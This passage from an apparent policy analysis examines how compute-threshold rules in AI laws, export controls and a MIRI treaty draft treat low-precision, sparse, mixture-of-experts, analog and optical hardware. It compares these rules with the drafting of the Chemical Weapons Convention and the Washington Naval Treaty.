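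Estimates of how much an operation in one format is worth in another have also changed quickly. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reported large deviations from the 2024 scaling law two months after that law was published. It also found that at low precision, adding training data beyond a certain point makes the model worse. A month later, *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method and estimated the best precision at about 4 bits instead of 7 or 8. A treaty that had fixed the value of a 4-bit operation in 2024 would have been wrong by a factor of two or three by 2026.

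### One run under four rules

Laws and treaty drafts use, or could use, four ways of counting the operations in a training run. The first counts only floating-point operations, as the EU's AI Act does if read literally. The second counts every operation, as California does. The third weights each operation by its bit length, with a 16-bit operation counting as one. The fourth, in the MIRI draft, uses the raw or the weighted count, whichever is higher.

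The table applies these rules to two invented runs, one with 4 × 10²⁴ 4-bit operations and the other with 8 × 10²³ 32-bit operations:

| Rule | 4-bit run in FP4 | 4-bit run in INT4 | 32-bit run in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point only | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 8 × 10²³ |
| Any operation | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²³ |
| Weighted by bit length | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Raw or weighted, whichever is higher | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

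If only floating-point operations count, a developer near the limit has a reason to use integers instead. With 4-bit formats, renaming the format may be enough. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* recommends a format called E1M2, which has one exponent bit and two mantissa bits. Under the usual floating-point conventions, its non-negative values run from 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25, so they are the integers from 0 to 7 multiplied by a quarter. The same circuit could therefore count in full or not at all, depending on whether the manufacturer called it FP4 or INT4. *MixFP4* (2026) proposes choosing between FP4 and INT4 separately for each block of numbers, so a count limited to floating-point operations would depend on which format each block used.

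If every operation counts as one, developers get the most out of the limit with 16-bit formats. A 4-bit operation counts the same toward the limit but contributes less to training, while going from 16 to 32 bits adds only about 5 per cent to the effective parameters under the 2024 scaling law. A developer with plenty of chips would therefore train in BF16. One with a small cluster might still prefer FP4, because it would run out of time before reaching the limit.

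Weighting by bit length favours the shortest format that still trains well. The 4-bit run comes to exactly 10²⁴, which the MIRI draft would permit under this rule because it bans only runs above that figure. Each 4-bit operation is worth 65 to 95 per cent of a 16-bit one, so the run achieves the same as a BF16 run of 2.6 to 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The 32-bit run is over the limit, even though it achieves barely more than a legal BF16 run of 8 × 10²³ operations.

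Real 4-bit runs have a somewhat higher weighted count because part of the work stays in BF16. If that part is 15 per cent of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the weighted count rises from 10²⁴ to 1.45 × 10²⁴ and the run is illegal. Under the floating-point rule, the INT4 version of this mixed run would total 6 × 10²³ operations instead of zero, because its BF16 operations count.

The weighting also requires a choice between the bit length at which numbers are stored and the one at which they are multiplied. In the later training of its V4 model, DeepSeek rounds many of the parameters to FP4 but converts them to FP8 before the training multiplications, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A developer who entered the stored length of 4 bits instead of the 8 bits used in multiplication would halve the count for those operations.

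The MIRI rule gives developers no reason to use more or fewer than 16 bits, but it is ambiguous when one run mixes formats. Suppose a run contains 8 × 10²³ 4-bit operations and 1.2 × 10²³ 32-bit ones. The raw total is 9.2 × 10²³ and the weighted total is 4.4 × 10²³. The run is within the limit if the rule uses the higher of these two totals, but if the developer takes the higher value for each operation before adding, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁴ and the run is illegal.

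### Arithmetic without multiplication

Below 4 bits, a chip may no longer need to multiply. If every parameter is −1, 0 or 1, the chip can subtract, skip or add each input instead. Microsoft's BitNet models work this way. In 2024 their developers reported that a BitNet model with 3 billion parameters slightly outperformed a 16-bit model of the same size after 100 billion training tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9.91 against 10.04 (lower is better). At 700 million parameters BitNet was worse, at 12.87 against 12.33. A version released in 2025 had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²² operations.

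Those figures describe finished models that need no multiplications by their parameters. Training them still uses such multiplications. BitNet's developers keep a high-precision copy of the parameters during training to collect small adjustments, and the values that the parameters multiply have 8 bits. Kumar and colleagues explain that rounding only the parameters saves no computing on today's GPUs, which need both inputs of a multiplication in the same format. The GPU therefore performs ordinary multiplications in which one input is −1, 0 or 1, and these count in full under any rule that covers the format.

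A chip built for such models could really leave the multiplications out, but not all of them. Each linear layer needs three matrix products in training, and each product takes two operations per parameter and token:

- inputs × parameters, which gives the layer's output
- gradients × parameters, which passes the correction back to the previous layer
- gradients × inputs, which gives the adjustment to the parameters

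The last product does not involve the parameters, so restricting them to three values does not reduce its operations. In the other two, each multiplication and its addition become a single addition. If each addition counts as one operation, the total falls by a third, from six to four. A rule that counts "any operation" is therefore somewhat less accurate, but it still counts most of the run. TPP may miss much more, because it counts multiply-accumulates, and a chip that only adds performs none.

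Bitwise arithmetic saves more. If both inputs are either −1 or 1, a chip can store each one as a single bit and pack 64 of them into one word. One instruction compares two words and another counts the positions where they agree:

sum of 64 products = 2 × (number of agreements) − 64

Two instructions thus replace 128 conventional operations, and a literal count of instructions would be 64 times too low. *QuEST* reports stable training with 1-bit parameters and inputs, but 4 bits gave better models with the same compute. A developer who wanted the best model would therefore have little reason to use 1 bit unless the counting rule made it advantageous.

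Instead of multiplying two numbers, a chip can look up their product in a table stored in advance. Two FP4 numbers have only 256 possible combinations, so a small table can hold every product. Developers use look-ups mainly to run trained models on ordinary processors. It is unclear how a legal definition would treat look-ups, since reading a stored number isn't a mathematical operation in the usual sense.

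A 2024 design with about 3 billion parameters is the most ambitious attempt to train without matrix multiplication that regulators' advisers have noticed. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Harned suggests that it could cut training costs dramatically if it scales up "a few more orders of magnitude". He says it uses up to ten times less memory in training, but the developers claimed a 61 per cent reduction in training and a more than tenfold reduction only when running the model. Their largest run used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a five-hundredth of the MIRI ban threshold. For now, such methods matter more for rating chips that run models than for limits on training.

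### Zeros in a fixed pattern

Nvidia's sparse speed ratings, which are twice the dense ones, assume a pattern called 2-in-4 sparsity. In every group of four neighbouring parameters, at least two must be zero. The chip stores only the other two, along with a two-bit marker for the position of each, so four 16-bit numbers take 36 bits instead of 64. During a multiplication, the chip uses the markers to pick out only the two matching inputs, so it does half the work and finishes in half the time.

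The October 2023 BIS rule requires the dense rate for chips that can work in both dense and sparse modes. At its sparse rate, Nvidia's H20 would have had a TPP of 4,736 and a performance density of 5.8, just below the limits for a full licence requirement but high enough to require notification. At the dense rate, it needed neither a licence nor notification.

Sparsity would make training at most 1.5 times as fast as with dense arithmetic, because only two of the three matrix products in each layer involve the parameters. Applying the pattern only in the forward pass cuts the work from six operations to five. Applying it in the backward pass as well cuts it to four, but the chip then reads the parameters along columns instead of rows, so the zeros must fit the pattern in both directions.

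Nvidia's own method, published in 2021, increases the total amount of training. The developer trains a dense model, sets the two smallest parameters in each group of four to zero, and then repeats the training with those zeros held in place. ResNet-50, an image classifier, scored 76.2 per cent this way, compared with 76.1 per cent for the dense version, which is a good result for someone who wants a faster finished model.

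Setting some parameters to zero from the start of training can reduce the total number of operations. In *SPDF* (2023), researchers at Cerebras set 75 per cent of the parameters in the sparse layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to zero during the main training run, then restored them for fine-tuning on particular tasks. They reported 2.5 times fewer operations in the main run without a significant loss of accuracy on those tasks. The saving was less than fourfold because some of the computation stayed dense. The model was tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence that sparse training would work at 10²⁴ operations.

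The Cerebras wafer can exploit such a model because it skips any zero, wherever it falls. A GPU limited to the 2-in-4 pattern benefits less, and one running in dense mode multiplies the zeros like any other number. The same training run can therefore have different operation totals on different hardware, even though the finished models would be the same. If the dense version takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a GPU in dense mode performs all of them, while a chip that skips every zero performs 8 × 10²³ and stays under the MIRI limit.

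Low precision also creates unintended zeros. In NVFP4, any number with a magnitude below 0.25 after scaling rounds to zero. If the numbers in a block follow a bell curve, about 7 per cent of them do. A product is zero when either input is, so a chip that skips all zeros could leave out about 13 per cent of the multiplications. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports a related effect, with 4-bit training producing about three times as many zero gradients as BF16.

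A sparse speed rating for such a chip has no natural maximum. With 90 per cent zeros, its rating could be ten times its dense speed, and with 99 per cent, a hundred times. The dense rate is a better basis for a capacity limit because it is a fixed property of the hardware, but it would understate these chips if sparse training became normal.

### Parameters that sit idle

Most of the large models above use a design called mixture of experts, which also saves work by skipping some parameters for each token, without setting them to zero. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In Nemotron 3 Super, the router picks 22 of the 512 experts in a layer, and the model uses only 12.7 billion of its 120.6 billion parameters for any one token.

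The formula of six operations per parameter and token therefore has to use the active parameters. The chip never multiplies anything by the parameters of an expert that the router did not pick. For Nemotron 3 Ultra the difference is tenfold:

| Parameters in the formula | Operations |
|---|---|
| 55 billion active | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 550 billion held | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations lies between the two figures. If the count used all the parameters, the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk because of operations that were not performed.

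The lower count excludes idle parameters, although they do contribute to the model. Different tokens use different experts, so over a whole text the model uses many more than 55 billion parameters. Developers choose this design because it gives a better model for the same number of operations, but so does any improvement in algorithms, and a count of operations cannot measure that benefit. Counting idle parameters would mix operations with model size, and a developer could reduce the total by training a smaller dense model for longer with the same amount of computing.

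Idle parameters still take up memory, so a memory test can detect them. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training Nemotron 3 Ultra needs about 8,800 gigabytes, the capacity of 110 H100s and nearly seven times the MIRI draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Four-bit arithmetic barely reduces this, because the main copy of the parameters and the optimizer state normally stay in FP32. The trained model needs much less memory to run, since at 4 bits per parameter it takes up about 275 gigabytes, which fits on four H100s. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* reports that four-bit storage helps mixture-of-experts models most. In the 30-billion-parameter model it tested, about 84 per cent of the parameters belong to inactive experts, and compressing them adds no computation.

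The memory test would weaken if developers also used fewer bits to store the values they keep in memory during training. *Full-Stack FP4* does this for part of the optimizer, but so far only in a model with 3 billion parameters.

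## Optical and analog hardware

Some experimental hardware represents numbers as electric currents or as the brightness of light, and the physics of the device carries out thousands of multiplications and additions at once. These numbers have no bit length, and the device performs no steps that an inspector can count. By contrast, even a 1-bit number has a bit length, and a chip that adds instead of multiplying still performs countable steps.

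The US export rule of October 2022 covered such hardware by name, and the revision of October 2023 removed most of that wording.

### Multiplying with current and light

*DARTH-PUM* (Wong, Feinberg and Ghose, 2026) explains how a memory array can multiply a matrix by a vector. The array is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. Each resistor holds one number from the matrix as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip then applies the numbers of the vector as voltages, one to each row.

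By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals the voltage times the conductance, so each resistor multiplies. All the resistors in a column feed the same wire, where their currents add up. If two rows carry 0.2 and 0.3 volts, and the resistors in one column have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens, the current at the bottom of the column is:

(0.2 × 10) + (0.3 × 20) = 8 microamps

This is called in-memory computing, because the matrix stays in the cells that multiply by it. A conventional chip spends much of its time and energy fetching the matrix from memory. The cells store numbers as conductances, which can't be negative, so to represent negative numbers designers often use two resistors per number and give them voltages of opposite sign.

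Optical devices work on the same principle. A modulator lets through an adjustable fraction of a light beam, which multiplies the beam's brightness by that fraction. Several beams then fall on one detector, which measures their total brightness. Other designs split beams and let them interfere, which also produces a weighted sum at the detector.

An analog grid with 128 rows and 128 columns produces 128 sums of 128 products each. A digital chip would need 16,384 multiply-accumulates to get the same result. The analog grid does not carry out these operations in sequence or use a clock to separate them. An engineer can still count the digital operations the grid replaces, but that count describes the calculation rather than how the device performs it.

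A voltage has no bit length either, since it can take any value within its range. In practice, noise and the circuits at the edge of the grid limit how many values the chip can distinguish.

### What noise and conversion cost

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert its inputs from numbers to voltages or light, then convert the results back. A 128 by 128 grid needs 128 conversions in each direction, or 256 in total, which is one for every 64 multiply-accumulates. A larger grid needs fewer conversions per multiply-accumulate, but it also adds up more noise in each column.

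Wong and colleagues describe two common converters for the output. One compares the signal with a reference that rises step by step, which takes up to 256 steps for an 8-bit result. The other halves the range at each comparison, so it needs only eight comparisons, but it is harder to run in parallel. Both types take a substantial share of the chip's area and energy.

The converters also discard information. The exact sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers can take 23 bits, but an 8-bit converter keeps only 256 of about eight million possible levels. In optical hardware, greater precision also requires more light because photons arrive at random. Distinguishing 256 levels takes roughly 65,000 photons at full brightness, and each additional bit takes four times as many.

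Wong and colleagues put the effective precision of one analog memory device at about 6 to 12 bits. Designers can exceed that precision with bit-slicing, which splits a long number among several arrays. For example, a 4-bit number becomes two 2-bit numbers in separate arrays. Each array does its own multiplication, and a digital circuit shifts one result by two places and adds the other.

Bit-slicing makes the bit length ambiguous. Suppose a chip multiplies 8-bit numbers by storing each weight in four 2-bit cells and applying each input one bit at a time. A single 8-bit multiplication then takes four arrays and eight rounds, or 32 small analog multiplications. If a regulator multiplies the number of operations by their bit length, the same work scores 8 when counted as one 8-bit multiplication and 64 when counted as 32 2-bit multiplications.

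### How the 2022 rule counted analog units

The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided having to determine the bit length of analog units by using a fixed value of 8. Paragraph a.3 of its 2022 chip entry took the number of trillions of operations per second that a chip's analog units could perform and multiplied it by 8, whatever the units' precision. The threshold was 4,800, the same as for digital chips, so an analog chip reached it at 600 trillion operations per second. If a chip had both analog and digital units, paragraph a.4 added their scores.

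Eight bits was a reasonable choice because it lies within the range Wong and colleagues give. The clause also applied to "multi-value" and "multi-level" units, whose cells can take more than two values. In the bit-sliced chip above, each of the 32 small multiplications would have counted at 8 bits, even though each cell holds only two bits.

The rule's "primitive computational units" included ordinary multiply-accumulate units, analog multipliers and spiking units. They also included units that use photonics, non-linear optics, memristors (resistors that keep their last setting) or magnonics (computing with waves of magnetisation). Hardly any of the unconventional types were for sale as fast AI chips in 2022, so the agency was writing for hardware that might come later.

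The rule's formula, 2N − 1 operations for each update of an output with N inputs, makes sense for a weighted sum. Multiplying N signals by N weights takes N multiplications, and adding the products takes N − 1 additions. For a 128 by 128 grid that produces new results a billion times a second:

(2 × 128 − 1) × 128 × 1 billion = 32.6 trillion operations per second

32.6 × 8 = 261

But modifiable weights count as inputs too, so each output of the grid has 256 inputs, 128 signals and 128 weights:

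(2 × 256 − 1) × 128 × 1 billion = 65.4 trillion operations per second

65.4 × 8 = 523

The second figure follows the wording, but it counts nearly twice as many operations as the grid replaces, which suggests that whoever wrote the formula was considering only the signals. Both scores are far below 4,800, and a chip would have needed ten such grids, or a single grid with 388 rows and columns, to reach that threshold.

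| How the 128 by 128 grid is counted | Trillion operations/s | Multiplied by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 rule, weights fixed | 32.6 | 8 | 261 |
| 2022 rule, weights modifiable | 65.4 | 8 | 523 |
| TPP, if the inputs count as 8-bit | 32.8 | 8 | 262 |
| TPP, if the inputs count as 16-bit | 32.8 | 16 | 524 |

The 2022 rule gave an analog grid with modifiable weights the same score that TPP would give a 16-bit digital chip of equal speed. Such grids rarely achieve more than 12 bits of precision, so the score usually overstated their performance. For a control meant to catch dangerous chips, that errs on the side of caution.

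Two other features made the clause weaker than it looks. The first was the condition on transfer rate, which also applied to analog chips. In-memory chips are designed to avoid moving data, so a fast one could have stayed under that limit even if its designer wasn't trying to escape the rule.

The formula also depended on outputs being "updated", which assumes that the device works in discrete steps. Some analog computers work continuously instead. Microsoft's optical computer, for example, feeds its output back into its input, and the signals change continuously until they converge on an answer. A regulator could choose a sampling rate and count each sample as an update, but the score would then depend on that rate.

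### What happened to the clause in 2023

When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the entry, it deleted paragraphs a.1 to a.4, the 2N − 1 formula and the list of unusual technologies. The revised entry covers integrated circuits that have "one or more digital processing units" with a high enough TPP. A purely analog chip has no digital processing unit, so the entry doesn't cover it, however fast it is.

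Purely analog chips are rare, however. A neural network needs steps other than matrix multiplication, and digital circuits on the same chip usually perform them. The 2023 text is ambiguous about such hybrids. Grammatically, the digital units must have the TPP, which suggests leaving out the analog part. But the technical note adds up TPP over "all processing units" on the chip without limiting them to digital ones.

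Suppose a hybrid chip scores 3,000 from its digital circuits and another 3,000 from an analog grid. The 2022 rule would have added the two scores and covered the chip if its links were fast enough. Under one reading of the 2023 rule, the total is 6,000, which is over the limit. Under the other, the total is 3,000, so coverage depends on the density tests.

Other parts of the 2023 text look like leftovers from the old approach or signs that BIS still wanted some coverage. The list of example chips includes "in-memory processors", as in 2022. A note to the companion entry for computers mentions analog and hybrid computers, but the entry covers them only if they contain a chip that meets the limit.

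The lower tier of controls, which doesn't restrict exports to China, covers otherwise unlisted chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. It never mentioned digital units, and in 2023 BIS tied the 8 trillion figure to multiply-accumulates. An analog chip can meet that test if someone specifies how many multiply-accumulates it replaces.

BIS explained the change as a way to simplify the calculation, and nothing in that explanation suggests that it meant to decontrol analog hardware. None of the 78 topics in its reply to public comments concerns analog chips, and neither does its description of the new entry, which it presents as an expansion of the controls. Most likely, BIS replaced a complicated unit of measurement with a simple one and dropped the analog clause along with the old unit. Alternatively, BIS or its technical advisers may have considered analog chips too weak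 to matter, which was true at the time.

The simpler unit did improve the treatment of another kind of in-memory chip. Wong and colleagues describe memory arrays that perform digital logic, for example by combining two stored bits into a third. The 2022 rule included "bitwise operations", so it counted each such step as an operation with a bit length of 1. An 8-bit multiply-accumulate takes very roughly 800 of these steps. An array that performs 1,000 trillion steps per second would have scored 1,000 under the old rule, but its TPP is about 20, which is a much better measure of its usefulness for AI.

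BIS has since amended the entry. The Federal Register (2025) of 14 February discusses a note added that year to the part for the most powerful chips. Such changes concern who needs a licence and when.

### The older entry for optical computers

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list has covered optical computers in a separate entry since the 1990s. The entry, numbered 4A004 in the US and EU versions of the list, also covers systolic array computers and neural computers. It sets no minimum speed, so it covers even slow laboratory machines.

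The definition of an optical computer covers only machines that represent data with light and whose logic elements consist of directly coupled optical devices. This describes the machine researchers hoped for in the 1980s, in which one optical switch controls the next. Current optical AI processors use light for multiplication, then convert the results back to electronic signals before the next layer of the network. A manufacturer could fairly argue that the optical devices in these processors are not directly coupled and that computing a weighted sum is not a logic operation.

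The definition of a neural computer probably fills only part of the gap, because it requires hardware that can adjust the strength and number of its connections based on earlier data. That includes a chip that learns by itself, but probably not an in-memory chip that runs a neural network using weights trained elsewhere and then loaded onto it.

The Wassenaar list also has an entry for optical integrated circuits that process signals, but it covers only chips with a built-in laser diode, and many designs use a separate laser. Another entry covers "neural network integrated circuits" without defining them. Read literally, the term would include every AI accelerator on the market, but governments apparently did not read it that way, since BIS needed a new entry in 2022.

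In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a paragraph to 4A004 for machines that also reach the performance limits for AI chips. It did the same to eight other entries, so the addition may have been routine. Because those limits now refer to digital units, an optical computer would probably reach them only if it contained a digital chip that did.

An entry without a threshold would be a poor model for a treaty in any case, because it covers harmless laboratory equipment and depends entirely on a description of the technology. This entry's drafters correctly predicted that light would be useful for computing but were wrong about how it would be used.

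### What the devices have done so far

The fastest well-documented optical processor comes from Lightmatter, a US company, which described it in *Nature* in April 2025. It has four optical cores, each with a 128 by 128 grid, and performs 65.5 trillion operations per second, or 500 million results per second for each output. It uses a 16-bit number format in which groups of values share a scale factor. The processor ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (a language model from 2018) and a network that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of digital chips in many of the tests.

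The processor would have scored 1,046 under the 2022 formula, less than a quarter of the threshold. Its TPP is 1,048 if its bit length is taken to be 16, and an H100's TPP is 15 times that.

In-memory chips are at a similar stage. A research chip IBM described in 2023 has 64 grids of phase-change memory, which is made from a material whose resistance depends on how a pulse of heat has arranged its atoms. The chip can run in a more accurate mode or a faster one.

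| Chip | Trillion operations/s | The same per watt | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 16-bit | 65.5 | 0.8 | 1,048 |
| IBM, accurate mode, 8-bit | 16.1 | 2.5 | 129 |
| IBM, fast mode, 8-bit | 63.1 | 9.8 | 505 |
| H100, FP16 | 989 | 1.4 | 15,830 |
| H100, INT8 | 1,979 | 2.8 | 15,831 |

Energy efficiency is the main reason to build analog hardware, so the results in the third column are disappointing. Lightmatter's processor does less computation per watt than an H100, and IBM's beats the H100 only in its less accurate mode. The comparison also overstates IBM's relative efficiency, because the H100's 700 watts include power for 80 gigabytes of fast memory, while IBM's chip holds about four million weights and cannot run a large model.

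Projected advantages are much larger. Microsoft described its optical computer in *Nature* in September 2025 and estimated that a mature version could reach 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, nearly 180 times the H100's figure. The machine Microsoft built has 256 weights. It classified small images, helped reconstruct a medical scan and solved a problem in settling financial transactions.

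Speed-up claims also depend on the baseline. Wong and colleagues report that their proposed chip, which combines analog and digital in-memory circuits, runs a language model 40.8 times as fast as an analog accelerator that leaves all its other work to an ordinary processor. This is good evidence that moving data between the accelerator and the processor wastes a lot of time, but it doesn't show that the proposed chip would be faster than a GPU.

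Lightelligence, another optical computing company, published its processor in the same issue of *Nature* as Lightmatter. The processor has a 64 by 64 grid that runs at up to a billion cycles per second, or about 8.2 trillion operations per second. The company emphasised its short delay of about 3 nanoseconds per cycle and tested it on optimisation problems that need many quick steps in a row. Short delays help with such problems, but training a large model depends far more on total throughput.

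None of these devices trained the models it ran. Their developers did that on digital hardware and loaded the results.

Training inside optical hardware has worked on a small scale. In 2024, researchers at MIT trained a 132-parameter network on an optical chip to recognise spoken vowels. A team at Tsinghua University reported training optical networks with millions of parameters, using light for most of the calculation. A language model at the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ limit would have tens of billions of parameters or more.

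Handling the weights is a harder problem for training on analog and optical chips than low precision. Precision is probably not an obstacle, since Nvidia has trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in 4 bits. But the weights change at every training step, so an in-memory chip would have to rewrite all its cells each time, which is slow and wears out many of the materials. Optical modulators are easier to reset, but Lightmatter's four cores hold only 65,536 weights at once, so one pass through a model with 8 billion parameters requires loading them about 122,000 times. Fetching those weights from ordinary memory takes as much time and energy as it does on a digital chip.

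Spiking hardware has been built at larger scale, partly because the largest systems are digital. A spiking chip imitates nerve cells, which stay inactive until their input passes a threshold and then send a pulse. A cell that receives a pulse adds the weight of that connection, so the chip does little multiplication, and a cell has no work to do while its neighbours are inactive. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 such chips. Intel gives its peak speed as 20,000 trillion operations per second. If those were dense 8-bit operations, the system would have a TPP of 160,000, about the same as ten H100s combined.

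That figure is probably too high, because Intel's efficiency claims assume networks with up to 90% of their connections missing, and TPP counts only dense arithmetic. Even if the figure is taken at face value, the system, then the largest of its kind, would be under the MIRI draft's cap of 253,440 TPP.

### The devices and the 28-nanometre floor

Intel's spiking chips and IBM's in-memory chip easily meet the MIRI draft's requirement of a 28-nanometre process or newer, but the M1076 from the US company Mythic doesn't, because it is made on a 40-nanometre process. The M1076 stores weights as charge in flash memory cells, and Mythic rates it at 25 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits that is a TPP of 200, so it would take 1,268 of these chips to exceed the cap.

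Optical circuits benefit even less from a new process. A waveguide has to be a few hundred nanometres wide to guide infrared light, even if the factory can print 28-nanometre transistors. Production lines for silicon photonics therefore commonly use processes of 45 to 130 nanometres. Some companies make the optical part from materials other than silicon. Q.ANT, a German firm, builds its processors from lithium niobate, a crystal to which transistor generations don't apply.

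Most optical processors also contain a modern electronic chip, and the draft doesn't specify how to treat the combination. A test device that Lightmatter presented in 2020 joined a 14-nanometre electronic die to a 90-nanometre optical one. If an inspector assesses the package as a whole, it includes an advanced chip and was designed for AI, so the draft covers it. If the inspector assesses each die separately, only the electronic one is advanced, but the optical one does the multiplying. An owner could then declare an AI chip with a TPP close to zero.

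On the broad reading of the draft, where any linked set of chips can form a covered cluster, the process node does not matter. The inspector still needs a TPP, and the draft's formula uses the bit length of the multiply input. For Lightmatter's processor, that could be the 16 bits of the number format or the smaller number of bits the converters handle. An owner of 400 such processors would be well over the cap at 16 bits and under it at 8.

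This gap matters very little today. Matching the computing capacity of sixteen H100s would take 242 of Lightmatter's processors, which would draw 19 kilowatts instead of 11. Lightmatter doesn't offer them in such quantities, and now concentrates on optical links between digital chips. Those chips still do all the arithmetic, so it can be counted. A single Lightmatter processor running at half speed would need nearly ten years to reach even 10²² operations, and someone would first have to work out how to train a large model on it.

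It is hard to judge how long that will remain true. Optical and analog computing have been promising for decades, but converters and memory have repeatedly cancelled most of the gain. An optical processor would need a fifteenfold improvement to match a 2022 GPU, which would not be absurd for a young technology. A treaty could speed up this improvement by restricting the design of faster digital AI chips while leaving optical dies below the floor unrestricted. Investors who could no longer fund the digital chips would then have a reason to consider optical ones.

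## Drafting a definition that survives changes in hardware

If a treaty covered every device that can train or run an AI model, whatever its physics, investors would gain nothing by moving to optical chips. But it would also cover phones and office laptops, which is far more than anyone wants. Most ways of closing a gap in a definition have a similar drawback. Two older treaties give some idea of these drawbacks. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 defined warships by weight and gun size.

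### A broad ban with a separate list

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. The text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, covers all toxic chemicals and the substances used to make them, except those intended for permitted purposes such as medicine, farming and research, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill or harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The test of intended purpose is known as the general-purpose criterion. It makes a new poison illegal as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon, even if the treaty's negotiators did not know of it.

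Inspectors need something narrower, because they can't visit every factory that handles a harmful substance. An annex lists particular chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules, is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. The other two cover chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses. The schedules determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check, but using a chemical as a weapon is illegal even if it isn't on a schedule.

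In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, was poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The substance was not in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations to protect intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new class of weapon. The attack was still illegal, but the convention's strictest declaration and inspection rules had not applied to the substance for two decades.

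MIRI's draft has the same two layers, a training ban that applies to any hardware and chip definitions that determine what inspectors can see.

Adding the Novichoks to Schedule 1 was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces most of the steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two families of Novichoks |
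| 30 November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of chemicals of its own |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the first proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The council rejects Russia's proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
| 27 November 2019 | The members adopt both proposals by consensus, after Russia drops one of its groups |
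| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the members |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

(Costanzi and Koblentz date the first proposal to 25 October. Kelle's date is exactly 90 days before the council's recommendation, and 90 days is what the treaty allows.)

The two sides also disagreed about how broadly to describe the chemicals. The joint proposal defined two families by their general structure, which Kelle estimates would cover about 300 billion possible molecules, excluding ring-shaped variants. Russia's version of the same families covered seven molecules. Critics of the broad version objected that some of the molecules it covered might not be very toxic.

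The members adopted the broad families, but also one of Russia's entries, a single molecule. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that close relatives of that molecule would remain unlisted. That August, less than three months after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with an unlisted agent that combined features of two of the new entries. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

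A list of chips would age faster, because manufacturers release new ones every year. If a treaty has to list hardware, it should describe families of devices by their shared features rather than by product name, since an entry for the RTX 4090 would have missed the RTX 4090 D.

### What a device can do

A functional test covers any device that someone could configure to train or run AI, whatever its maker intended. It would include gaming cards, 40-nanometre accelerators and optical processors. Scher and colleagues see a similar need for a broad definition of AI itself, because a treaty that banned only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop some other method.

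One drawback is the test's enormous scope. Another is that the people who have to apply it may be unable to. Kelle describes this problem with the chemical families, where a chemist can compare a molecule with the description but officials without that training need a list or a software tool. Similarly, a customs officer holding a circuit board cannot tell what a programmer could make it do.

A list of examples helps that officer, as long as the treaty says that unlisted devices may also be covered. Otherwise, lawyers may argue that the examples limit the general wording. If every example is a digital chip, the maker of an optical chip could claim that its product is a different kind of device, so the list should include some unusual devices. An illustrative list also avoids the dilemma that governments faced over the Novichoks, because they can leave out a sensitive entry without exempting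 it.

A treaty could also presume that a new device is covered until the treaty's technical agency has assessed it. The owner or manufacturer would then have to supply the evidence, which matters most for chips without data sheets. Scher and colleagues already use presumptions elsewhere in their draft. A broken chip counts as working until officials have certified its destruction, and anyone who trains above the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

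The presumption would delay harmless products and force manufacturers to reveal designs early. The United States or China could also exploit it in trade disputes, because the MIRI draft would let either one veto the agency's decision and so hold up the other's new chips. A deadline would help. For instance, if the agency had not rated a device within 90 days, the manufacturer's own figure could apply until it did.

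Researchers would need an exemption for prototypes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar one for laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. For hardware, an allowance based on the area of the processing dies would work better than one based on the number of chips, because a single chip can be the size of a whole wafer.

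### Ships designed to the limit

The Washington Naval Treaty used numbers to define the ships it limited. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships, the largest class of warship. The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, with a standard displacement above 10,000 tons or a gun calibre above 8 inches. Each new capital ship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches. The treaty also capped each navy's total tonnage. Britain and the United States were allowed 525,000 tons each, enough for fifteen ships of the maximum size.

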